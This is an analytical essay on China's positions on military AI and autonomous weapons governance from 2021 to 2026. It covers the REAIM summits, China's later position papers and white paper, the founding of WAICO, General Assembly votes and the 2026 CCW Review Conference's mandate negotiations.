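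The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* cited reports that the United States had been pushing a reluctant China towards such an agreement, and noted that China's initial readout put the sentence at the very end of its main section. This placement is weak evidence of reluctance, particularly since the foreign ministry listed the statement among the meeting's "common understandings" the next day. The statement fills part of the gap that the 2021 paper left on nuclear command, but it sets out no procedures, and Sullivan described it as a starting point for further work through military channels.

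### Who endorsed what

The Declaration gained endorsers quickly after its revision. Amber Wang reported 45 in mid-November 2023, not including China, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. By March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The list in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) extends well beyond America's close allies to countries such as Libya and Malawi.

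China did, however, join the United States in agreeing to the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague in February 2023. According to Just Security, about 80 states joined the government meeting and 57 agreed to the text. The organisers had not invited Russia. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the text.

REAIM's (2023) Call to Action was easy to accept. It described AI as offering "great opportunities" along with risks that nobody could yet foresee, much like the opening of the 2021 paper, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote of "great opportunities as well as unforeseeable security challenges". It encouraged dialogue, shared knowledge and national strategies, but contained few concrete measures. China still recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post (*US,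 China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*).

Representatives of more than 90 states attended the Seoul summit, and 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The United States supported it, but China did not. When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit, spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles and said other parties had recognised them well, but she did not mention the Blueprint or say why China had declined to support it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

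Support was lower at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states there, 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action on the second day, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported. The count in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. Neither China nor the United States is on the list. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that this was the first of the three texts to have neither country's support. (Dawn's report has China staying out of the text from The Hague as well, which is a mistake.)

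The reasons reporters gathered in A Coruña mostly concern countries in general. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies (Free Press Journal, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

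### Whether China objects to the forum or the content

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) after the Seoul summit that China is always wary of agreements it did not help to design. If that is right, China might accept much the same content from the UN or from a process it had shaped. Herman also thought China saw such texts as attempts to limit its military use of AI, so his account includes an objection to their content as well as to the process.

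There is good evidence for the part about the forum. South Korea's summary of the Blueprint emphasises international law, human responsibility, reliable AI, appropriate human involvement and explainability, and China had called for nearly all of these in 2021 or 2022. In Seoul, the Chinese delegate Ma Shengkun urged major powers to be prudent and recommended risk assessment, staff training and "graded and specialized management", according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). "Graded and specialized management" looks like another translation of "tiered and categorized regulation". China repeated its 2021 position at the summit, then declined a similar text. Two months later, in Lima, it accepted nuclear wording from the United States that was narrower than the wording in the text it had declined.

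But China cannot have found REAIM itself unacceptable, since it endorsed the Call to Action. The texts became more demanding after that. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in Seoul that the first summit had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. Analysts had told Amber Wang the year before that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

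In October 2023, between the first two summits, Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese statement of principles, and Mao cited it when asked about Seoul. Having its own framework to promote may have made China less willing to endorse another group's. At an event in Beijing on 30 June 2026, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, similarly said that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

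The Pathways to Action should have been easier for China to endorse in some ways. REAIM (2026) called for technology cooperation that takes account of developing countries' needs, and it left out nuclear weapons, although REAIM's expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control over their use. But the document also recommended legal reviews, audit trails, incident reporting and a national official responsible for military AI. It proposed that governments share information about their oversight and explore visits to one another's facilities, if national security allowed. All of this was voluntary, but China and the United States both declined to endorse it.

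The forum explanation works fairly well for general principles but less well for practical measures. The two texts China accepted, in The Hague and Lima, would not require it to test a weapon differently or share the results with anyone. The Declaration and the Pathways contain more demanding measures, and China endorsed neither. The Netherlands and South Korea have since taken some of REAIM's ideas to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions in 2024 and 2025. China could not object there that the work belonged at the UN.

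## China's later proposals and its record at the UN, 2023 to 2026

After launching its Global AI Governance Initiative, China submitted its views on military AI in April 2025 under the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject. It has since published a white paper on arms control and proposed a new set of principles to the Assembly. Comparing these texts with the two position papers shows which demands China kept, changed or dropped. Its conduct in the treaty talks is a harder test of its positions, because there it has to respond to other governments' proposals.

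### Which ideas lasted

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in 2023, covers AI in general. In its one sentence on military AI, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. The ministry's April 2025 submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, covers only military AI. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, has a short part on military AI and a paragraph on emerging technologies in general.

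The most recent text is a speech that Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, gave on 8 October 2026 to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Sun proposed four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. The last column of the table is based on a news report of the speech, China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), so an idea marked "not reported" may still have been in the speech.

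| Idea from 2021 or 2022 | Initiative, October 2023 | Submission, April 2025 | White paper, November 2025 (AI and emerging fields) | Sun's speech, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pursuit of absolute military advantage | Missing; only prudence | Recurs | Missing; prudence, and a promise not to join an AI arms race | Recurs, as "superiority" |
| Human control | Changes: developers must keep all AI under control | Recurs for "relevant" weapons | Recurs, "to prevent unauthorized actions" | Recurs |
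| Tiered and categorized regulation | Recurs, with testing by level of risk | Recurs, in the 2023 form | Missing; quality control and risk response instead | Probably recurs, as "differentiated regulation" |
| People-centred AI for good | Recurs | Recurs, applied to military AI | Recurs | Not reported |
| Opposition to exclusive groups | Recurs, with a complaint about supply chains | Missing | Recurs, aimed at rules made by "country blocs" | Not reported |
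| Help for developing countries | Recurs, with a call for more representation | Changes to "capacity-building cooperation" for all | Representation, but no call for aid | Not reported |
| A UN-centred forum | Recurs, with support for talks on a new institution | Recurs: the UN's "due role" | Recurs: a "pivotal role" | Recurs: "a role" |

Human control appears in every column, though the white paper gives an unusual reason for it, which is to prevent unauthorised actions. That is mainly a commander's concern, and it fits Kania's view that Chinese commanders want central control. It does not by itself protect civilians, since a weapon can follow its orders exactly and still kill them, but the white paper separately requires compliance with international humanitarian law. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, wanted relevant weapons to stay under human control "at all times",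 according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

The 2021 demand about suspending weapons was among the few that an engineer could have tested, but the Initiative, the April submission and the white paper's part on AI all omit it. A government that read only these later texts would not learn that it should fit the radar-hunting munition with a recall link. China has not withdrawn the demand.

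The later texts make it clearer which country China has in mind when it discusses military advantage. The white paper's opening chapter accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and in 2026 Sun made the same accusation against the United States by name. Both complaints concern nuclear and conventional forces more than AI. The English text of the 2021 paper has "advantage" rather than "superiority", but the difference probably means nothing, because Li Song said "absolute military superiority" when presenting that paper, as the South China Morning Post reported.

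China also promised in the white paper that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence it said it "advances its military intelligence", which in context seems to mean putting AI into its forces. The promise is hard to check because China did not explain how it distinguishes modernisation from an arms race.

In 2023 China added some detail to its idea of tiered regulation by proposing a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. In April 2025 it made the same proposal for military AI, in almost the same words. To carry this out, an army would need to decide, for example, whether a radar-hunting weapon is riskier than software that plans fuel deliveries, and what extra testing the riskier one needs. China has still not described the risk levels or suggested who should assign weapons to them.

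The UN is more prominent in China's later proposals than it was in 2021. The military paper called for a "universal international regime" and did not mention the UN by name, although China presented it at a UN meeting. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI. It has been more reserved about the UN's role in military AI, referring to a "due role" in April 2025 and an "appropriate role" in Shen's speech. The April submission, made seven months after China declined the REAIM text in Seoul, also welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties", which could include forums outside the UN.

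### Shared wording and direct citation

Much of the shared wording is weak evidence that one text was based on another. For example, the 2021 paper, the Initiative and the April submission all call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, but in the white paper China uses the same four adjectives for its arms control policy as a whole. The phrase would probably have appeared in the later AI texts even if their drafters had not read the 2021 paper.

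There is better evidence for the April submission, which names the 2021 paper, lists all eight of its headings and repeats the unusual description of the human as "the final subject of responsibility". The white paper also names the 2021 paper. The clearest link to the ethics paper is the CCW working paper in which China (2025) cited both position papers by title. That working paper is dated 27 November 2025, the day the white paper came out.

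The Initiative's sources are less certain. It closely resembles the 2022 ethics paper. Both put ethics first, call for AI to remain "always" under human control and oppose "exclusive groups". Officials may well have worked from the earlier paper, but the Initiative does not cite it. They could also have drawn on China's domestic rules, since the ethical norms of September 2021 already included constant human control. The source of Sun's principles is also uncertain, since the news report mentions no earlier document.

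### Digital sovereignty and WAICO

China has also added proposals that the two position papers did not contain. It followed the Initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025, and in July 2026 it submitted another position paper to a new UN body on the security of information technology. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents "digital sovereignty" as the position paper's new principle. Under this principle, every country has the right to choose its own path in AI and its own AI products, and nobody should force it to take sides.

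In 2021 China already opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, and it wanted fewer barriers to technology. But those demands were mostly about what powerful countries should stop doing, while digital sovereignty gives a right to the country that buys the technology. That right would suit a government that wants Chinese AI and is under American pressure to refuse it, as well as China, which wants to sell its AI.

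*China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites Reuters on a topical example of the principle. The US government moved on 12 June to block people living outside the United States from the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company, and Anthropic abruptly suspended access to those models worldwide. A right to choose a product would not have helped those customers much, because it does not oblige anyone to sell. The 2023 Initiative comes closer to covering the case, since in it China opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

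The cyber paper is more concrete than the 2021 paper in two places. According to Tao and Sun, China wants countries not to damage one another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. This rule covers conduct, and a victim would at least know that something had happened, even if it could not prove who did it. China also proposed a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, so it has now named a risk to test for. Neither proposal deals with autonomous weapons.

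Creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was a bigger step than publishing another paper. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai in July 2026, during China's annual AI conference. Fewer countries signed than have endorsed any of the three REAIM texts, but founding an organisation is a heavier commitment than endorsing a non-binding statement, and more countries may join later.

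WAICO does not fit well with some of China's earlier language. In 2021 China wanted a universal regime, but WAICO starts with 29 members, which joined at a Chinese event rather than through the UN. China could fairly reply that any organisation has to start with some members. It would be harder for China to keep arguing that a group of willing states should not draft rules before all states have joined the talks. Tao and Sun do not mention any military role for WAICO, so it is not yet an alternative to the CCW.

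### China's condition for a treaty

In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), delivered to the First Committee that October, China supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". It wanted states to reach consensus first on what LAWS are and on the scope of the rules. This is more cautious than the position it stated orally in April 2018, when it wanted to negotiate and conclude a ban on use. In the Lieber Institute article, Mako found nearly the same condition ("when conditions are ripe") in a Chinese statement from 2024.

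It is reasonable to settle definitions first, because delegates who disagree about whether a recallable drone is a LAWS could spend years on a treaty without noticing that they want to ban different things. However, scope is usually one of the main subjects of negotiation, so requiring states to agree on it beforehand means they must do most of the work before treaty negotiations begin.

The condition also makes China's position depend on other countries. Consensus on scope requires the agreement of Russia and the United States, which have both resisted new legal rules. As long as either refuses, China can support a treaty in principle without having to block one itself. This makes a stance that Mako already considered low-risk even safer for China.

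China supports binding arms control more concretely in other fields. In the white paper, it calls a negotiated, legally binding instrument "the fundamental solution" to an arms race in outer space, and it points to a draft treaty that it wrote with Russia in 2008 and updated in 2014. It also reports that it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024. For military AI, it asks for a "governance framework" but offers no draft text and proposes no inspections. China could draft a treaty even though software is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, and its 2022 working paper already contains a rough outline of one.

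By September 2026 part of the condition looked close to being met, because the GGE's consensus report included a description of LAWS, along with draft prohibitions and rules. China could still say that scope was unsettled, since the report left governments free to take a different view later, but it had become harder to say that states had no common idea of what they were discussing.

### Votes in the General Assembly

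No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, and these resolutions cannot force the CCW to negotiate, so states can use their votes to state a position at fairly little risk. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee voted on a resolution that urged states to complete the elements of an instrument on LAWS before the CCW's 2026 Review Conference. Mako reports that 156 states supported it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

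The abstention is consistent with China's condition, if one thinks the resolution was pushing towards a treaty too early. It fits less well with China's CCW working paper of the same month, in which China welcomed the GGE's work and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible". Mako does not report China's reasons for abstaining.

The next resolution went further, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The First Committee approved it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, but does not say whether China voted in favour, abstained or was absent. A vote in favour would suggest that China now thought it was time, or nearly time, for negotiations, while an abstention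 would have repeated its position from the year before.

China has also used the Assembly to press its demand for fewer restrictions on technology. In October 2021, two months before the military paper, it and several other countries submitted a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. According to the white paper, the resolution asks states to remove undue restrictions on developing countries, and the Assembly adopted new versions of it at two later sessions. Sun announced another for 2026. China evidently accepts that some restrictions are justified, since it keeps export controls of its own, including regulations on dual-use goods that took effect in December 2024.

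### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on new weapons, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol ready by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to finish in 2027. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

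At the preparatory meeting for the conference in September, China's delegate had supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the CCW and hoped that the conference would agree by consensus on "a mutually acceptable mandate". The quotations come from an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Other delegations were more direct that morning. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a place for discussion. China's position was between theirs, since it favoured developing rules but did not ask for treaty negotiations. China's call for a mandate that everybody could accept meant, in practice, one that Russia could accept, because any mandate would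 need Russia's agreement.

The majority did not get its protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which usually mark text that states have not agreed on. Supporters of a treaty then kept making concessions, and by about two o'clock on Saturday morning, under the draft, states would only "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

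The second loss may matter more than the first. Delegates can elaborate a treaty whatever they call the activity, but the mandate no longer indicates what the instrument should do, and it leaves open whether the result will be binding. The states have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Løvold was much harsher and concluded that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for international law in this area, but its detailed account of the drafts is useful even to readers who disagree with that conclusion.

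Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text, and the Associated Press reports the same accusation from activists. Neither account mentions China. China may have supported the stronger drafts, or it may have preferred the weaker ones and let others object. In September its delegate had asked for a mandate within the CCW that every party would accept, and the outcome matches that request, at least in form.
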